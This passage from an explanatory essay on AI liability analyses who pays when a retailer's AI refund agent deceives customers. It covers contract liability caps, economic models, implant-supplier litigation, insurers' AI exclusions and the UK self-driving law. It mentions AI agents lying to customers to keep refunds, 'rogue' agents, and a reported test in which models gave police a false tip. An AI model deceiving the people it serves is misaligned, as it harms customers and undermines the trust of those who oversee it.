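If retailers can see the improvement, it doesn't matter how the law divides the loss between them and the developer. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960. Gabison and Xian draw on it to suggest that AI providers and users should divide liability by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. They also discuss a competing principle that puts liability on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. That would often be the provider, because users may be unable to detect or correct a defect. Providers may object to this because they can't predict how customers will use their agents. The refund case partly supports their objection, since the retailer chose the score.

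Even when the improvement is visible, the developer needs at least 150 of the 200 retailers to pay the full £0.2 million. It will fall short if more than a quarter of them expect never to pay for the harm, perhaps because they doubt that anyone will discover it.

### Careful retailers with nothing to pay

The failure-to-prevent model gave the retailer good reason to monitor its agent, but it may do little to fund the training fix. Suppose a legislature extends the offence to AI agents and all 200 retailers monitor theirs well enough to have a defence. They will pay no fines for the remaining £80 million of harm, so they have little reason to pay for an AI model that halves it.

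Adding civil damages to the offence would restore that reason. Alternatively, courts could treat the choice of model as part of a retailer's reasonable procedures. The Home Office already advises companies to check the firms that act for them, and Gabison and Xian note that American law can hold a company liable for carelessly choosing an agent.

However, a court can hardly blame a retailer for failing to buy a safer model that nobody sells. One developer would have to make the fix first and hope that courts would later expect retailers to buy the safer model. Once that developer had published convincing test results, a retailer that chose an untested model to save money would find its own precautions harder to defend.

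### Twelve months of fees

A retailer's contract with its developer will probably limit what it can recover in a lawsuit. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at "the total amount customer paid to OpenAI during the twelve months" before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its models, cap what either side can owe at the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services" over the past year, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. The clause also excludes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a similar 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas.

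If each retailer pays £50,000 a year for the model, a retailer can recover at most £50,000 from the developer after a £10 million fraud, or 0.5% of the loss. With eight frauds expected among the 200 retailers, the developer would expect to pay £0.4 million of the £80 million in losses. For the developer to bear three quarters of the harm, the limit would have to be £7.5 million per retailer, 150 times the annual fee.

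OpenAI's terms of January 2026 lift the limit for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities, according to ConductAtlas. Gross negligence in training would be difficult to prove, since most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include one for customers who face claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. CSIS reports that the leading developers offer similar promises, but that these do not cover fraud, cyberattacks or harm from an agent's autonomous actions. A retailer may therefore get help from the developer if its agent copies a photograph, but would not if the agent lied to customers.

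The retailer may not be able to negotiate better terms. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few firms sell the most advanced models. But CSIS adds that developers can't yet price their own risks, let alone their customers'. A developer that accepted more liability would also charge more.

OpenAI may update its services during the contract, and in its 2025 services agreement it promises notice when an update materially reduces functionality. An update that made a model more likely to lie about refunds might not count as such a reduction, so the retailer could, without being told, be monitoring a different model from the one it tested.

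English law gives the retailer a few ways around a contractual limit on liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, but the Act may not apply if foreign law governs the contract. A company that has paid damages can claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. But the developer might not be liable to the refund customers, because negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss.

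Fines are even harder to pass on. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the breach. A retailer convicted of fraud could expect similar resistance if it tried to recover its fine from a developer.

A contract does not limit the claims of people who never signed it. Hugging Face's right to sue OpenAI, for example, does not depend on what OpenAI's customers agreed to. But developers may still be able to shift the cost of such claims onto their customers. Arnold warned in 2023 that wealthy developers could make smaller firms indemnify them for harm that those firms could neither prevent nor afford, and recommended that Congress restrict such indemnity clauses. Arnold also expected the smaller firms to be sued first, because they deal more directly with the people harmed.

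### Buyers who cannot tell which model is safer

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why sellers of good used cars can struggle to get a fair price. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. A developer that spends £30 million on making its model honest has the same difficulty if retailers can't tell its model from a rival's.

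Retailers can test a model before buying it, but a short test may miss behaviour that develops as training continues. Even an accurate record of a model's conduct would be weak evidence at first. If a better model cut a retailer's annual chance of fraud from 4% to 2%, about 96 retailers in 100 would see no fraud in a year with the old model and 98 would see none with the new one, so someone would have to compare records from many retailers to see the difference.

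Competition can worsen the developer's position. Anthropic warned in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every plausible risk in such filings, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic has cut any tests. But this problem is what one would expect if customers value speed and ability more than safety they can't observe.

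Open release weakens nearly every way that liability on deployers can reach the developer. The developer of a free model has no fee to raise, and common open-source licences disclaim responsibility for defects. The developer also can't make users install a corrected version. A retailer may have modified the model so heavily that nobody can show where the problem began, or the developer may be in a country where an English judgment is difficult to enforce. The retailer could instead pay a specialist to make its copy safer and share the cost with other users, but each of them would save money by waiting for someone else to pay.

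### What economic models predict

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier modelled a product whose user may injure a third person. In their model, if users can pay for all the harm they cause and know how safe the product is, it is better to hold only users liable, because they will then take care and demand safe products. If users can't pay the full damages, it may be better to make the manufacturer pay the rest.

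The second rule could make the training fix worthwhile. If each retailer had only £2 million in assets, the developer would pay the other £8 million of any £10 million fraud. It would then bear 80% of the expected harm, which is enough by itself to justify the fix. But Hay and Spier also found that this rule can distort safety when users differ in wealth. A developer would pay more for frauds by poor retailers than by rich ones, even if they all used the same model in the same way.

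*Liability for Robots II* (Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, 2022) proposes that operators pay for harm caused by their own negligence, and that manufacturers pay for harm that remains when nobody was negligent. In the refund example, a retailer that failed to monitor its agent would pay for the resulting harm. If all 200 retailers monitored properly, the developer would bear the full £80 million and make the fix. A court would still need to decide whether scoring an agent on money kept was itself negligent, since otherwise the developer would pay for the retailer's mistake.

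Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled the AI supply chain more directly in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). A developer chooses how capable and safe to make a general model, then a second company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The analysis found that a weak minimum imposed only on the second company can make the final product less safe than no rule at all, because the developer can do less, knowing that the other company must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies could improve safety and leave both better off.

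That model deals with safety standards, not damages, so it does not show that suing retailers would make agents more dangerous. None of the three models uses data on what AI developers spend, and their conclusions depend heavily on what each company can observe and afford. The models do suggest that rules aimed only at deployers work best when deployers are rich and well informed, which many small shops using AI agents are not.

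### What happened to the suppliers of medical implants

Better evidence of what happens when liability reaches a supplier comes from medicine. In the 1980s, Vitek, a small Texas company, made jaw implants that contained Teflon from DuPont. Many of the implants broke apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted or stopped sales of materials for permanent implants.

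In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. They found no significant change in the suppliers' own materials patents, so there was no sign that the threat of liability had led suppliers to invent better materials. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

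An AI developer might also withdraw from a market instead of making its model safer. The developer in the refund example earns £10 million a year from its 200 retailers. If it became liable for all the harm, it would expect to pay £70 million even with the fix (£30 million for training and £40 million in damages). It could stay in business by charging each retailer at least £0.35 million more. Retailers that had been paying £0.4 million each for the harm would accept the increase, but retailers that had never paid for it might go back to employing clerks. That would be a good result if the agent was worth using only because customers bore the losses, but not if it brought large benefits that nobody paid the developer for.

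The comparison with DuPont has limits. DuPont sold a general material and had little control over how Vitek designed its implants, whereas a developer can retrain its model and may keep adjusting it after the sale. Implant makers were also a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost very little by leaving the market. A developer that depends on selling agents to businesses would lose much more.

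In another study, Galasso and Luo found that bad publicity can encourage safer products. In 2009, American hospitals discovered that CT scanners had given hundreds of patients far too much radiation. After extensive press coverage, patents for technology that reduces this risk increased relative to patents for other medical devices. Hospitals could compare the doses that scanners delivered, and patients had begun to ask about them. Retailers have no equally simple measure of how likely a model is to deceive their customers.

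### Insurers and agents

Insurers could provide something close to that measure. A company that insures hundreds of retailers would see which models led to claims, and could charge retailers less if they used safer models. If the training fix cut a retailer's premium by £0.2 million, the retailer would have a reason to pay for the fix without understanding how it worked. An insurer that paid a claim could usually take over the retailer's right to sue the developer, though it would face the same contractual limits as the retailer.

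In 2026 many American insurers were doing almost the opposite. Since January, they have been able to add a standard clause to general liability policies that excludes injury, property damage and certain advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. An exclusion proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

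Agents are a particular problem for cyber insurance, which normally pays out after a hack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that insurers, including MSIG and QBE, were reviewing their policies after the summer's incidents. In October the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over rogue agents, according to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). Insurance executives expected that the heads of AI companies might be sued over their models' behaviour, in which case policies that protect directors and officers might have to pay.

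Older policies often cover AI by accident because they never mention it. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in such "silent" cover and that insurers had largely not priced it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* noted that some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. Chubb, a large insurer, describes AI as a "multiplier" of existing risks such as cybercrime rather than a source of entirely new kinds of claims.

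Silent cover does little for safety, because a retailer pays the same premium whichever model it uses. An exclusion gives the retailer a reason to care how safe its model is, provided that it knows about the exclusion and could pay for the harm. If it couldn't pay, the customers would bear the loss. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

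CSIS gives two main reasons for the insurers' caution. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well the customers supervise them, so they can't charge careful companies less. They also fear that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. If the 200 retailers' agents went wrong independently, an insurer covering them all would expect about eight frauds a year and would hardly ever see more than 16. If every agent learned to lie whenever one did, the insurer would face a 4% chance each year of 200 frauds costing £2 billion. The average annual cost is £80 million in both cases, but many more insurers could survive the first.

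A few insurers have started to price the risk. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and that Beazley asks customers about their AI controls before insuring them. Specialist policies generally pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would then have both the data to compare models and a financial reason to use it. But it had only just raised $10 million in October, so its approach is largely untested.

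Developers struggle to insure themselves too. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than the multibillion-dollar claims it faced. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had not fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned in the filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Direct liability would therefore be a fairly good way to make developers bear the cost of ordinary frauds, but not of the worst accidents.

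### Relying on liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability for much of what safety regulation might otherwise achieve. Like Bessent, David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's AI policy, argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reported. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to. The warning came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given police a false tip in a test, according to Stanciuc.

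A reasonable argument for this approach is that damages depend on the harm a company actually causes, so officials do not have to predict which precautions a new technology will need. Developers can choose how to reduce harm, and a developer whose models harm nobody pays no damages.

But existing law may not make developers pay. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that nobody might be liable under current law even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Trahan's CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill would each make developers directly liable in some cases, but Congress had passed neither by early December.

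Bessent's principle that creators should be liable for what they build is also hard to reconcile with AI companies' contracts. Even if courts consistently held retailers liable for their agents, contracts that limit developers' liability to 12 months' fees would leave developers with very little of the cost. The principle fits the Hugging Face attack better, because no such contract limits the victim's claim.

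### The British rule for self-driving cars

The UK has gone further with self-driving cars by moving responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself from the person behind the wheel to a company, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorise each type of vehicle, and each must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence. That person must still take over when the car issues a valid request to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

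The company does not automatically become guilty of the driving offence instead. Regulators can fine it, require changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold important information. Injured people can claim compensation separately under a 2018 law, which makes the car's insurer pay for accidents the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

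This arrangement avoids several of the problems in the refund case. A developer can't use its terms of sale to escape duties it owes to a regulator. Buyers don't have to judge the software's safety alone, because the government assesses it before authorising the car. The company must also show it is financially sound, which makes it more likely to be able to pay. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

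The same rule would be difficult to apply to every AI agent. Driving is a fairly well-defined task, and under the Act, self-driving cars are expected to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A general model may handle refunds for one company and write software for another, and no single test covers both. A passenger in a self-driving car also normally chooses only the destination, whereas the retailer chose the score that rewarded lying. A similar law for refund agents could hold the developer responsible for the model's tendency to deceive, but it would have to keep the retailer responsible for the score.
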